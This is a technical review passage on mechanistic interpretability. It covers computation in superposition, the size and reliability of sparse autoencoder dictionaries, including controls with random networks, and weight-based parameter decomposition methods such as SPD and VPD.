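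### Packing small networks into a large one

In 2024 Lucius Bushnaq and Jake Mendel extended computation in superposition from logic gates to arbitrary small networks. Their framework, circuits in superposition, embeds T small networks, each with d neurons per layer, in one large network with D neurons per layer, where D is less than Td. On any one input, at most z of the small networks are active, and the others receive only zeros.

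The large network represents each neuron of the small networks by a group of its own neurons, and each of its neurons belongs to many groups. When few small networks are active, most neurons in a group are free of interference, so averaging over the group recovers the value of the neuron it represents. The large network's weights are the sum of the small networks' weights, after each small network's weights are translated to act on the groups that represent its neurons.

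Bushnaq and Mendel concluded that the number of small networks can grow with the number of *weights* in the large one, up to about D²/d², ignoring logarithmic factors and the effect of z. A small network has about d² weights per layer, so the small networks together can have about as many weights as the large network. Bushnaq and Mendel doubted that any construction could do much better, because every operation takes some minimum number of bits to specify.

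In this framework, the circuits have Td² weights per layer when written in their own coordinates. A dictionary with a direction for each of the circuits' Td neurons has TdD numbers, so it is D/d times as large as the circuits, whatever T is.

### How noise spreads between layers

The first version of the framework underestimated how noise builds up. Linda Linsefors and Bushnaq published a corrected version in 2025. Active circuits leak some signal into inactive circuits that share their neurons. The inactive circuits' weights are still part of the large network, so in the next layer they process the leaked signal and pass some of it back to the active circuits. Each contribution is small, but inactive circuits far outnumber active ones. Unless something suppresses it, the noise grows by a factor of about √(Td/D) per layer, which is more than 1 whenever the network uses superposition. The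 returning noise first appears in the second layer, so single-layer toy models can't show it.

In the corrected version, any two circuits share at most one large neuron for each small one, and the sharing changes from layer to layer. Each circuit must also ignore small disturbances while it is inactive. A large neuron that serves only inactive circuits then stays at zero, so noise can pass only through the few neurons that active circuits use. The mean squared error therefore grows in proportion to the number of layers instead of exponentially.

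The limit on T is still proportional to D²/d², but requiring every circuit to be accurate on every input divides it by z². With ten circuits active (z = 10), the limit is a hundred times lower.

A later experiment tested the construction with hand-set weights. It packed 557 circuits, each four neurons wide, into a network 1,000 wide. When a separate on/off signal was on, each circuit had to rotate a two-dimensional vector by its own fixed angle five times in a row. With one circuit active, the average circuit beat guessing the mean through four rotations, but all 557 did so through only two. With three active, at least one circuit failed at the first rotation. The errors grew faster than the theory predicted, apparently because the noise became strong enough to switch on neurons that should have stayed off, which let through more noise.

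In the comments, one of the experimenters said the framework works when T(d/D)² is below 0.004. For this network, that limit allows 250 circuits with 1,000 neurons in total, which involves no superposition. If the same threshold held for a network 10,000 neurons wide, it would allow 25,000 circuits, with ten circuit neurons for every real one.

The experiment is also an example of directions that follow a rule. The circuits have 2,228 neurons per layer, so a dictionary of their directions would have 2.2 million numbers per layer, 250 times as many as the circuits' 8,912 weights. But a short program assigns the groups of neurons, using even spacing and prime numbers to limit overlaps, and the circuits differ only in their angles, so the program and a list of 557 angles would be enough to describe both the dictionary and the circuits.

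*Ping pong computation in superposition* (Gibson, 2025) avoids noise completely when exactly one circuit is active. Gibson divides the layer into blocks and assigns each circuit a pair of them. The input includes a code for the pair, which the network uses to switch off every other block. The data then moves back and forth between the two blocks, and the weights connecting them perform the circuit's computation. With 100 blocks there are 10,000 ordered pairs, each of which can hold a different circuit, and identifying a pair takes only about 13 bits. Switching blocks off requires only a binary number for each block in the pair, so Gibson saves space by alternating between this encoding and one that uses a separate neuron for each block.

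A commenter on the post raised a problem with the set-up. If the input can encode the active circuit in any way, the encoding could contain the circuit's weights, and the network would need only a general-purpose emulator to run any circuit. We would then learn little about the network from the limit on T, because the information would be in the encoding of the input. Similarly, when a short wiring list relies on a very large table of directions, much of the information may be in the table.

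### Overlapping codes in trained networks

People designed all of these networks, and training may produce something different. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler and colleagues, 2025) reports codes like Adler and Shavit's channels in small trained networks. One of these networks had 16 neurons in its first layer and was trained to compute a formula with eight clauses. Training produced overlapping codes, even though there were enough neurons to give each clause its own and avoid interference.

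Adler and colleagues suggest that training finds overlapping codes, even when there are enough neurons to give each clause its own, because there are many more overlapping codes to find. For example, with 16 neurons, there are about 519 million ways to give each of eight clauses its own neuron, but about 10²⁶ ways to give each clause any set of four neurons, though many of those would work badly. Overlapping directions are therefore weak evidence that a network computes more features than it has neurons.

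*Computation in Superposition: Two Handcrafted Models* describes a six-neuron network that learned to recognise the names of eight athletes. Some of its neurons each provided evidence for several athletes, as one would expect with superposition. Others worked in pairs, giving each first name a score and the matching surname the opposite score. The scores for a correct name add up to zero, and any other total counts as evidence against the name. Two neurons can check any number of names this way, if no first name or surname appears in two pairs. The information is stored in the scores, each of which would need at least 20 bits for a million pairs. These neurons don't represent which athlete the name belongs to, so a dictionary with one entry per athlete would list features that they don't compute.

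### The dispute over compressed computation

The earlier experiments with 100 inputs and 50 neurons began with *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025). The network represents the inputs as random directions in a residual stream of 1,000 dimensions, adds the output of a 50-neuron MLP, and reads the results back along the same directions. The target output for each input x is x + ReLU(x). The network achieved a lower loss than the simple solution, which handles only half the inputs. Braun and colleagues suspected that the network's solution depended less on sparse inputs than computation in superposition should, so they called it compressed computation instead.

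Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to the random directions. Because the directions overlap slightly, passing x through the residual stream gives (I − M)x instead of x, where the matrix M contains the overlaps. The MLP has to correct for this, so its actual target is ReLU(x) + Mx. It can lower its loss by approximating the linear term Mx, and its neurons lay mostly within the 50 directions in which that term is strongest.

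A network trained with this mixing returned to the loss of the simple solution as soon as Bhagat and colleagues trained it further with M set to zero. In tests with random matrices, the advantage was greatest when the entries of M were typically about 0.03 in size. Random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically overlap by about this much (1/√1,000), so the original design happened to have nearly the best amount of mixing. Shi and colleagues note that these results come from single training runs. The explanation is also incomplete, since a network that Bhagat and colleagues built by hand from M beat the simple solution but not the trained network.

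In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained the network without the mixing, using the fourth power of the error as the loss. On this loss, the simple solution scored 28 times higher than their network. Every exponent they tried above 2, from 2.5 to 8, spread the errors about equally over all 100 inputs. They also applied the activation strengths from one input to the neurons used by another. In every pair they tested, the strongest output then corresponded to the second input, so the set of neurons identifies the input.

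Heimersheim is an author of all three papers, so the researchers are partly correcting their own work. Together, the papers show that a network can learn to compute in superposition, but that a good loss doesn't prove that it has. Developers train language models with a different loss, cross-entropy, and it isn't clear which of these cases language models are closer to.

Even the number of parts in the original network is in dispute. Braun and colleagues found a separate output mechanism for each of the 100 inputs, while *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) found a single mechanism shared by all 100.

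### How regular the learned directions are

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also provide the best evidence that learned directions can have a short description. Their network has 10,000 weights. They replaced the input weights with just two values, one for the few neurons that each input uses and one for all the others. They calculated the output weights from the input weights with a standard formula, a scaled pseudoinverse. Apart from the list of which neurons each input uses, this description has three free numbers, and it raised the loss by only 13 per cent.

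The sets take roughly 2,300 bits, or about 23 per input, while the weights take 80,000 bits at 8 bits each. The particular choice of sets hardly affects performance. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim generated random sets of five neurons, used each neuron equally often, and swapped neurons between sets to reduce the overlaps. The resulting network had a loss 12 per cent above the trained one. A short program can produce such a network, which performs about as well as the trained one, but describing the trained network itself still requires listing its sets.

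Some of the detail is also hard to summarize. Neurons that serve more inputs tend to have smaller weights, which explains about two thirds of the variation in the large weights. But the weights varied almost as much in a designed code where every neuron served the same number of inputs. The task is unusually regular, too. The network has only two features per neuron, and each output depends on a single input, so there is no arbitrary wiring to record. *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters* (Gibson, 2026) reports similar sparse codes in a small network with a different task, but does not yet fully explain how that network works.

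Training can also produce dense codes. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained networks to make the AND of every pair of 100 inputs available to a linear readout, usually with 1,000 neurons and three active inputs. Every neuron contributed to every output, unlike in the constructions of Hänni and colleagues. Each neuron's input weights took one of two values, for example 0.1 for about three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest, with no visible pattern in which inputs received which value.

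For any two inputs, these weights divide the neurons into four groups. Let A be the average activation of the neurons with the positive weight for both inputs, C the average for those with the negative weight for both, and B₁ and B₂ the averages for the two mixed groups. If the other inputs are off and every neuron has a small bias of 0.05, then

4 × (A + C − B₁ − B₂)

is 1 when both inputs are on and 0 otherwise. Other active inputs add noise, which averaging over many neurons reduces. By Newgas's approximate calculation, this dense arrangement is less noisy than the sparse one when few inputs are active. Training also included a penalty on large weights, which favours spreading a computation over many neurons.

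Listing sets of neurons doesn't shorten the description here, because every direction uses all the neurons. But the same formula gives approximate readout directions for all 4,950 pairs. These directions contain 4.95 million numbers, about fifty times as many as the layer has input weights, and nearly all of them can be derived from those weights. Newgas found a similar pattern of readouts even when the first layer kept its random starting weights, which fits the proof by Hänni and colleagues that random weights are enough.

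A related result from language models is a reason not to treat random-looking directions as a discovery about the network. Shi and colleagues cite experiments in which SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored almost as well on several evaluations as fully trained ones. A random seed would be enough to specify nearly all of such a dictionary, but the good scores probably reflect the evaluations more than the network's features.

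Language models may also be far from the theoretical limit. Bushnaq has reported very early results in which splitting the weights of models such as GPT-2 small into independent parts rarely gave more of the simplest parts than a layer has neurons. One possible reason is that facts share circuits. The capital of France and the location of the Eiffel Tower are both "Paris", so a model may not need a separate circuit to recall each.

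If that is right, a layer computes at most about one feature per neuron, and each MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons. A dictionary with 25,000 latents has about eight times as many entries. For the residual stream after eight layers, features left over from earlier layers could account for nearly all of the difference, since the eight layers have 24,576 MLP neurons in total, but they could not account for the size of a dictionary with a million latents.

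## Whether the extra latents belong to the network or to the data

If a layer computes only thousands of features, the extra latents in a dictionary of a million may come from the text. Language contains a vast number of recurring situations, and each affects the activations whether or not the network treats it as a separate category. An SAE that reconstructs those activations from a few latents at a time may end up with latents for individual situations. The dictionary would then be large because the data are varied, and its size would reveal little about how much the network computes.

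### A network that draws animals

Lucius Bushnaq, who co-developed the framework of circuits in superposition, made this objection using an imaginary network that draws animals on request. Its first thirty layers determine what to draw and summarise it in fifty numbers, such as furriness, size and tail length. The next thirty layers turn those numbers into shapes. These later layers have no variable for giraffes, because a giraffe is one setting of the fifty numbers.

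If someone set the fifty numbers to describe a unicorn, the later layers would draw one, even if the training data contained no unicorns. Now suppose somebody trains an SAE on those layers, using requests for far more than fifty kinds of animal. Bushnaq guessed that its latents would stand for "giraffe", "elephant" and so on, and that a wider SAE would add finer ones such as "fat giraffe". A researcher might mistakenly conclude from these latents that the network was simulating a much larger one with a neuron for every animal.

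The SAE does not recover the fifty numbers because it is trained to find sparse descriptions, and every drawing uses all fifty. Bushnaq argued that good summary variables are usually not sparse. Temperature and volume, for example, are useful in physics because they can occur in any combination, so neither is ever "off".

In a layer 1,000 wide, the directions of the fifty variables take 50,000 numbers to specify. A dictionary of 10,000 animals takes 10 million, 200 times as many, and still has no entry for the unicorn. The dictionary's size depends on how many animals the dataset contains and how finely the SAE can divide them, not on the later layers.

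### Many tasks, few at once

One participant in the same discussion accepted the example but doubted that language models resemble it. The drawing network does the same thing on every input, whereas a language model can do a huge number of things and does roughly one of them on each input. Each task might have a compact code like the fifty numbers, but a single code with separate variables for every task would have far more coordinates than the layer has dimensions, and probably more than the dictionary has latents.

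Such a code would also waste most of its capacity on impossible combinations. It could record at once the height of an animal in a drawing, the mood of a Latin verb and the politics of a newspaper columnist. Superposition lets different tasks share dimensions. The variables of one task may all be active together, but each is rare across all the text, so an SAE could find them.

Whether training produces one latent per specific animal or fifty reusable latents depends on two opposing pressures. The penalty on active latents favours one per animal. The limited number of latents favours the fifty reusable ones, because giving each of a thousand animals its own latent would leave fewer for other tasks.

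Given the reply, a dictionary can reasonably be larger than the layer. But the second pressure exists only while latents are scarce, and researchers choose the number of latents. The argument therefore gives no reason to keep widening a dictionary, and it implies that a wide enough dictionary would fail in the way Bushnaq described.

### A mixed case

Suppose a layer with 768 dimensions handles 1,000 tasks, one per token. Each task has ten independent yes-or-no variables, each of which is on half of the time and has its own direction. The network then has 10,000 features. An SAE could learn a latent for each variable, or divide each task's variables into groups and learn a latent for every combination of values within a group.

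| Variables per group | Latents | Average number active |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 5 |
| 2 | 15,000 | 3.75 |
| 5 | 62,000 | 1.94 |
| 10 | 1,023,000 | 1.00 |

All four dictionaries reconstruct the activations equally well. The reply is right that the dictionary must be much larger than the layer, since even the smallest has 13 latents per dimension. Bushnaq is right about the latents beyond 10,000. However, L0 improves with each successive dictionary, and the bit count is also better for the last dictionary than for the first. If latents are coded separately, the message takes about 62 bits per token with the first dictionary and 21 with the last.

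If the text contained only 300 of the 1,024 possible combinations for each task, the last dictionary would shrink to about 300,000 latents, even though the network would be the same. It would also have no latents for the other 724 combinations, which the network could still handle. The first dictionary would keep its 10,000 latents and cover all 1,024 combinations.

### Dictionaries for networks that have learned nothing

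One way to look for latents that come from the data is to train an SAE on a network with random weights. If the SAE's latents are still easy to describe, the network's training can't be the reason.

An early trial seemed reassuring. A participant in the discussion of Bushnaq's example, working with Aaron Mueller and David Bau, trained SAEs on the MLPs of Pythia-70m, a small open language model, before and after randomising its weights. With random weights, the best latents each responded to a single token, such as "man", but most latents responded to more than a tenth of all tokens, with no visible pattern. When the team kept the trained embeddings and randomised the rest, the best latents each responded to a few related tokens, such as "make", "makes" and "making". Bricken and colleagues also found latents much less interpretable with random weights in a similar control on their one-layer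 transformer.

A larger test was less reassuring. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (January 2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues studied Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with its untrained starting state and with versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. A language model described each sampled latent, then used the description to judge whether highlighted tokens in new passages activated that latent. For the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped at every layer they tested. Scores were near chance only in a control that gave the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token.

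The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Heap and colleagues also found relatively low scores for random versions of the smallest models, and the early trials used only small models. Dictionary size may partly explain these low scores, since a latent in a wider dictionary can be more specific and so easier to describe. Each dictionary had 64 latents per dimension, so the largest model, with layers 4,096 wide, had a dictionary of 262,144 latents. A dictionary of that size can therefore look about as interpretable as any other even when the network has learned nothing.

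Part of the explanation may be that any weight matrix, even a random one, preserves sparse structure in its input. If an input x is a sum of a few directions from a long list D, so that x = Dz with most entries of z equal to zero, then multiplying by a weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. The same few entries of z are still active, and only the directions have changed. Text is sparse in this way because each position contains one token out of tens of thousands. Heap and colleagues found signs in toy experiments that random MLPs can also make activations look sparser than their inputs, but they leave open whether preserving sparsity or adding it matters more in transformers.

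In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, while those in random models responded to only one or a few tokens at every depth. Heap and colleagues claim only that the usual scores fail to reveal anything extra that SAEs learn from trained models. A random network also does some computation, as the proof by Hänni and colleagues illustrates, and an SAE may describe that computation correctly.

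Even methods not designed to find the network's own variables can produce groups that people can describe. In *stefanhex's shortform*, a series of informal forum notes, stefanhex reduced activations to their main directions of variation and then clustered them. This did roughly as well as basic SAEs, and on a quick look each cluster seemed to have one meaning.

The connections between latents distinguish trained from random networks better than the latents' descriptions do. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained one SAE on the input of an MLP and another on its output, with 32 latents active in each. On each token they measured how strongly each active output latent depends on each active input latent, giving 1,024 numbers. Fewer of these were large in trained models than in random ones. The difference was fairly small with ordinary SAEs but grew considerably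 when SAE training also penalised the dependencies. Ordinary latents seem to match the MLP's computation a little better than chance, and an SAE can match it better when trained to.

### Dictionaries held near random directions

A second kind of control keeps the trained network and restricts the dictionary. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on the middle layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B. In some SAEs, they fixed the decoder or the encoder at random values. In others, they let each decoder direction move but kept its cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or more.

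They then applied standard tests. The probing test picks the single latent that best indicates some property of a text, such as its sentiment, and measures how well that latent predicts the property. Guessing scores 0.5. The editing test swaps the values of latents so that the model places Paris in Japan, for example, but still has its people speaking French. Its score averages success at changing the chosen fact with success at leaving the others alone. These are the results for one type of SAE with an L0 of 160:

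| | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Automated descriptions of the latents were also about equally accurate, at 0.88 with the decoder near its start and 0.90 with full training.

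The second row is less damaging than it looks, because a latent that must keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting direction can still point well towards a feature. It can have a similarity of 0.6 to a direction quite different from its start, while two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues also tried a limit of 0.95, which reduces the 0.6 to 0.31, but the editing score fell only to 0.68.

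With a completely fixed decoder, the score fell to 0.55. An edit that changed nothing would presumably score about 0.5, since it would fail the first half of the test and pass the second. This dictionary therefore hardly allowed any useful editing. In a later layer, every SAE scored between 0.49 and 0.51, including the fully trained ones, so the comparison there is uninformative.

Full training was significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons of probing and editing across both models and all the layers tested. So training matters, but good scores are weak evidence that it has recovered the network's own features. A dictionary can do better on probing just by having more latents because, as Korznikov and colleagues point out, some of tens of thousands of latents will match almost any property by chance.

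### Wider dictionaries and different seeds

A dictionary may contain the wrong latents even if it is the right size. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained SAEs with exactly 3,200 latents and the correct L0. When all features were equally common, one of four SAE designs found 99.9 per cent of them. The other three explained about 67 per cent of the variance but found almost none of the features, and one matched only 3 of the 3,200. When some features were much rarer than others, the best design found 43 per cent and the rest found 7 to 9 per cent, mainly the most common ones.

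This test is hard because, with 20 features active in 100 dimensions, a readout along one feature's direction picks up interference nearly half as strong as the feature itself. But the design that succeeded shows that the directions could be found, at least when all the features were equally common.

In real networks nobody knows the right size for an SAE, and changing the size changes the latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask, Bussmann and colleagues moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some of these latents added information that the smaller SAE lacked, so the smaller one was incomplete. Others could only replace latents it already had. The group also trained a second SAE on the directions of the first and found that many latents in large dictionaries were combinations of more general ones. A latent for Einstein, for example,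 broke down into ones for scientists, Germany and famous people. Smaller dictionaries leave things out, larger ones contain entries that are not basic, and neither result identifies a size that avoids both problems.

The latents can also change when the size stays the same. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, varying only the random seed. SAEs with different seeds shared only 30 per cent of their latents. Two of these SAEs would together contain about 223,000 different latents.

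The other 70 per cent aren't necessarily spurious. If every latent were a real feature and each run found a random sample of such features, there would be about 437,000 features in total (131,000 divided by 0.3). Ecologists use the same method to estimate a fish population from two catches. The true number would be higher if both runs tended to find the same common features. But if each run divides the same activations into different combinations, there is no larger list to complete. The overlap alone can't distinguish these possibilities. Paulo and Belrose prefer to regard a dictionary as a useful way of dividing up the activations rather than a full list of what the model uses. Dictionaries were also less stable across runs when the SAE kept a fixed number of latents active than when it used the older L1 penalty.

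### Interventions that can tell the difference

Shi and colleagues rank claims about features on a six-level scale. Reading a property from the activations supports only a claim near the bottom. Claims near the top require changing the feature and measuring the effect on the network's behaviour.

A simple version of this test would give the wrong answer for the animal-drawing network. Adding the "giraffe" direction sets all fifty numbers to their values for a giraffe, so the network draws a giraffe, as expected from the label, even though the later layers don't use the category.

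A test is more informative if the two explanations predict different results. One could start with a giraffe and change only its tail length, to a value that no animal in the data has. If the later layers use the fifty variables, only the tail should change. If they first recognise the species and then draw it, they should keep drawing an ordinary giraffe until the change is large enough to suggest another species. But such changes can take a real network outside its normal range, so a strange result might only reflect the unusual input, not how the network normally works.

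Another test is whether a smaller list of directions predicts a latent's effect. If the fifty variables already predict what adding "giraffe" or "elephant" does to every later layer, those latents add nothing to an account of those layers. If some later neuron responds only to the particular combination of variables that makes a giraffe, the smaller list will miss that effect, and the network does use the category. Repeating this test for a whole dictionary would estimate how many entries are needed to describe the network, for a given error and set of inputs.

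The editing test that Korznikov and colleagues used is less demanding. It selects which latents to swap based on examples of successful edits, so it shows that some set of latents can produce the change, but it doesn't test a prediction about any one latent. Directions close to random can often produce the change too.

Farnik and colleagues came closer by predicting the effect of each change in advance. They subtracted 1 from the strength of an input latent (typically 2.5) and compared the resulting change in an output latent with the change predicted from the slope between the two. The prediction was nearly exact for 97.7 per cent of 10 million pairs. However, they measured the effect on a latent of a second dictionary, not on the model's output, and most of the relationships were linear. Two dictionaries of animals, one on each side of a linear layer in the drawing network, would also pass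 this test.

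## Explanations built from the weights or from sparser networks

SAEs and transcoders describe activations, so varied text can give them latents that the network doesn't need. The weights are the same whatever the text, so an explanation made of pieces that add up to the weights might be no larger than the network, depending on how many pieces there are and how they are stored.

### Components that sum to the network

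*Interpretability in Parameter Space*, the January 2025 paper that introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), treats all of a network's weights as one long vector θ. It looks for components P₁, P₂, …, P_C that meet three aims:

- The components sum to θ (faithfulness).
- The network needs as few of them as possible on any one input (minimality).
- Each uses as little of the network's machinery as possible (simplicity).

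For each input, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output. It adds up the k most influential components and runs the network with only those weights. Training adjusts the components so that this reduced network gives the same output as the original. One further penalty keeps the sum of all components close to θ, and another keeps the active components simple.

The measure of simplicity is rank, the number of independent directions a matrix can write to. A matrix of rank one reads a single direction from its input and writes along a single direction in its output. What the paper's title calls mechanistic description length is, for an input x,

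length(x) = Σ_c s_c(x) × Σ_l rank(P_c,l)

where s_c(x) is 1 if component c is active on x and 0 if it isn't, and P_c,l is the share of component c that lies in weight matrix l. (Rank is hard to train on directly, so APD penalises a smooth substitute.)

One test of APD used the toy model of Elhage and colleagues with 40 features in 10 dimensions. Its weight matrix W has 400 entries and a rank of at most 10. W has a length of 10 on every input if it is treated as a single component. If it is split into its 40 columns, one per feature, the length equals the number of active features, so the split is shorter when fewer than ten are active. APD nearly found this split. Its learned components had an average cosine similarity of 0.996 to the columns of W, though their magnitudes were about 6 per cent too small.

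The formula counts only active components, so it gives no indication of how much space the whole list takes. For the 40 columns, that depends on the format:

| What one stores | Numbers |
|---|---|
| The original matrix | 400 |
| 40 components, each a full-sized matrix | 16,000 |
| 40 components, each an input direction and an output direction | 2,000 |
| Only the nonzero column of each component | 400 |

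APD uses full-sized components, so the memory it needs is the size of the network multiplied by the number of components. For the network with 50 neurons and 100 inputs described earlier, Braun and colleagues decomposed 100,000 weights into 130 components, or 13 million numbers. The last row of the table is no larger than the original because each component is nonzero in a different place. There is no reason to expect the components of a language model to separate this way.

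In the 50-neuron network, removing a random half of the components barely changed the output as long as the ones for the active inputs stayed. Some components also partly handled a second input. The experiment was meant to show that APD can separate more computations than there are neurons, but later doubts about whether that network computes in superposition weaken that evidence. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plan to test parameter decomposition on the version they reverse-engineered, where the right answer is better known.

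### Rank-one parts

APD also worked only within a narrow range of settings and required choosing k in advance. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD) doesn't need k and uses much less memory. It splits each weight matrix separately into rank-one parts, each the product of an output direction and an input direction. For a matrix with m rows and n columns, storing a part then takes m + n numbers instead of mn. For an MLP matrix in GPT-2 small, that is 3,840 numbers instead of 2.4 million.

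A list of C such parts is smaller than the matrix only if C is less than mn/(m + n), which is 614 for this matrix. The matrix's rank is at most 768, and standard methods such as singular value decomposition never need more parts than the rank. A decomposition that reveals superposition has more parts than that, so in this format it is always larger than the matrix. It can be described more compactly only if the parts have some further regularity, like the zeros in the toy example. If a layer computed as many features as the theory allows, with a separate part for each, the list of parts would be larger than the layer by about as much as a dictionary of directions is.

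To determine which parts the network needs for a given input, SPD trains a function that gives each part an importance g between 0 and 1. During training, SPD multiplies each part by a random number between g and 1. The network must still produce its original output, while a penalty pushes every g towards 0. Removing any amount of a part with an importance of 0 must therefore leave the output unchanged. SPD recovered the known mechanisms in all of APD's toy models and in two harder ones where APD had struggled.

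### A language model in ten thousand parts

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied a successor of SPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and layers as wide as GPT-2 small's. They call the method adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) because an optimiser also searches during training for the removals that do the most damage.

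The adversary is meant to prevent the weight-based equivalent of a dictionary with one latent per input. Such a decomposition could have a separate component for every text, each giving the right output on its own text, plus one more component to make them all sum to the network's weights. This works if all the other components are switched off together, but fails if any combination of them can stay on, because they would then disturb the output.

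This requirement seems to stop the list from growing when the researcher chooses a larger size. Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD with half, one, two and four times the number of parts in their main run, and each time 6,500 to 7,000 parts were active at least once per million tokens. Accuracy and sparsity also stayed about the same. With transcoders, the number of live latents grew almost in proportion to dictionary size. The number of live parts in VPD is therefore better evidence about the network than the number of latents in an SAE, although it may still depend on how strongly training penalises importance.

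The main run had 38,912 parts available for the model's 24 attention and MLP matrices. By a different criterion, average importance, 9,972 of them were in use at the end of training, and 205 were active on the average token. These are the storage costs, by arithmetic from the published shapes:

| | Numbers |
|---|---|
| The 24 weight matrices | 28 million |
| All 38,912 parts | 121 million |
| The 9,972 parts in use | 15 to 38 million |
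| The parts active on one token | 0.3 to 0.8 million |
| The network that computes the importances | 539 million |

The ranges arise because a part takes 1,536 numbers in an attention matrix and 3,840 in an MLP matrix. The second layer used 386 attention parts and 462 MLP parts, which together take 2.4 million numbers, about a third as many as the layer's 7.1 million weights.

VPD found so few parts that a list of them can be about as large as the network, or smaller. The 24 matrices have a combined rank of up to 18,432, nearly twice the number of parts in use. The totals therefore give no sign of superposition, though individual matrices may still have more parts than their rank. The small number of parts fits Bushnaq's earlier reports that splitting weights rarely gives more parts than a layer has neurons.

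The count of parts may also be too low. In Gibson's ping-pong construction, groups of eight circuits share their input or output neurons, and the eight rank-one matrices in a group add up to another rank-one matrix. A penalty on the number of active parts does not favour separating them. VPD therefore also penalises parts that are active often. Splitting a part into two that are each active half as often lowers this penalty by about one bit per use. Even so, in some decompositions a part seemed to do two unrelated jobs, depending on whether its input was positive or negative.

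### What the short list leaves out

The original model has a loss of 2.71. The loss is 2.72 with all the parts switched on, and 2.94 with only those that have a nonzero importance on each token (the short description). Bushnaq and colleagues calculate how far through training the original model was when it reached the same losses, which was 82 per cent for the first and 12 per cent for the second. Someone who only wants a model as accurate as the short description could therefore save compute by stopping training after about an eighth of the steps. Jenner's smaller-model objection applies here too, and the best answer is still that the parts are supposed to be the original network's own.

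The adversarial tests give mixed evidence on whether the supposedly unimportant parts are unimportant. After 20 steps of searching for damaging ways to remove them, the model's predictions differed from the original's by 0.83 nats of KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of predictions. After 320 steps, the difference was 40 nats, while guessing uniformly among all the tokens would give at most 10.8. Bushnaq and colleagues would like more robustness but argue that complete robustness is the wrong goal. In a network with superposition, inactive circuits contribute small errors that mostly cancel, but an adversary could remove only the errors of one sign. They don't know how much robustness is enough.

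The size of a circuit also depends on the test. When the model has to close the angle bracket in "< u , v", 14 parts reproduce the prediction if everything else is off, but they fail completely if an adversary chooses which other parts to leave on. For the shorter prompt "< u", an adversarial search pruned the circuit to 162 parts.

VPD still had some success in a test of prediction. Bushnaq and colleagues changed the output direction of one part to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, and the model became much more likely to do so. However, the researchers had picked an easy case, and conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved this with fewer side effects.

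The network that computes the importances is the largest item in the table, with eight times as many parameters as the whole language model. Its inputs are the language model's activations, including those at later tokens, so someone has to run the original model to find out which parts matter. One could leave this network out, just as the two-part code left the SAE's encoder with the sender, but a person with only the list of parts would then have to find the important ones by trial and error for each new text.

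Bushnaq and colleagues also state a description length in bits, which they use to group the rank-one parts into larger components:

Σ_i s_i × (log₂ k + α × r_i)

Here k is the number of groups, s_i is the number of tokens on which group i is important, and r_i is its total rank. The log₂ k bits identify a group to somebody who has the whole dictionary. The other term, weighted by α, is the description length of the group's matrices for somebody looking at a single token. Like the SAE's message length, the formula leaves out the dictionary itself.

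Before any grouping, naming 205 of 9,972 parts takes about 2,700 bits per token. The text itself takes at most 15.6, so VPD's description, like the SAE's, is not the shortest message. VPD does reduce how much a person has to examine to understand one token, to between 1 and 3 per cent of the decomposed weights. It does this partly by accepting a higher loss and partly by using a much larger network to select the parts.

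A list of active weights also doesn't explain what those weights compute. VPD's circuit diagrams show how strongly one part influences another, but nobody could calculate the model's output from a diagram alone. Bushnaq and colleagues call their measure a proxy and say they lack a principled way to measure how simple a part's computation is.

They also compared VPD with transcoders. When they trained each in its usual way, VPD lost less accuracy at a given sparsity, however they counted active parts. The advantage disappeared when they trained both on the model's final output, although the transcoders then did worse under tests that differed from their training. No one has shown that any of this holds for large models. Shi and colleagues note that the largest network decomposed this way is one to three orders of magnitude smaller than the Gemma 2 models, which have public dictionaries.

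### Training a network with few connections

One can also avoid the problem by training a network that is easier to explain. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained language models in which nearly all the weights are zero. After each training step, they kept the largest entries of every weight matrix and set the rest to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, so the model can't easily spread a concept over many neurons.

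The models learned from Python code. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. To extract the circuit for each task, they trained an on/off switch for every neuron and channel, with a penalty on the number left on, and froze those switched off at their average activation. They measured a circuit's size by its number of edges, the nonzero weights connecting the neurons and channels left on. At the same pretraining loss, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models. Deleting only the circuit severely damaged performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

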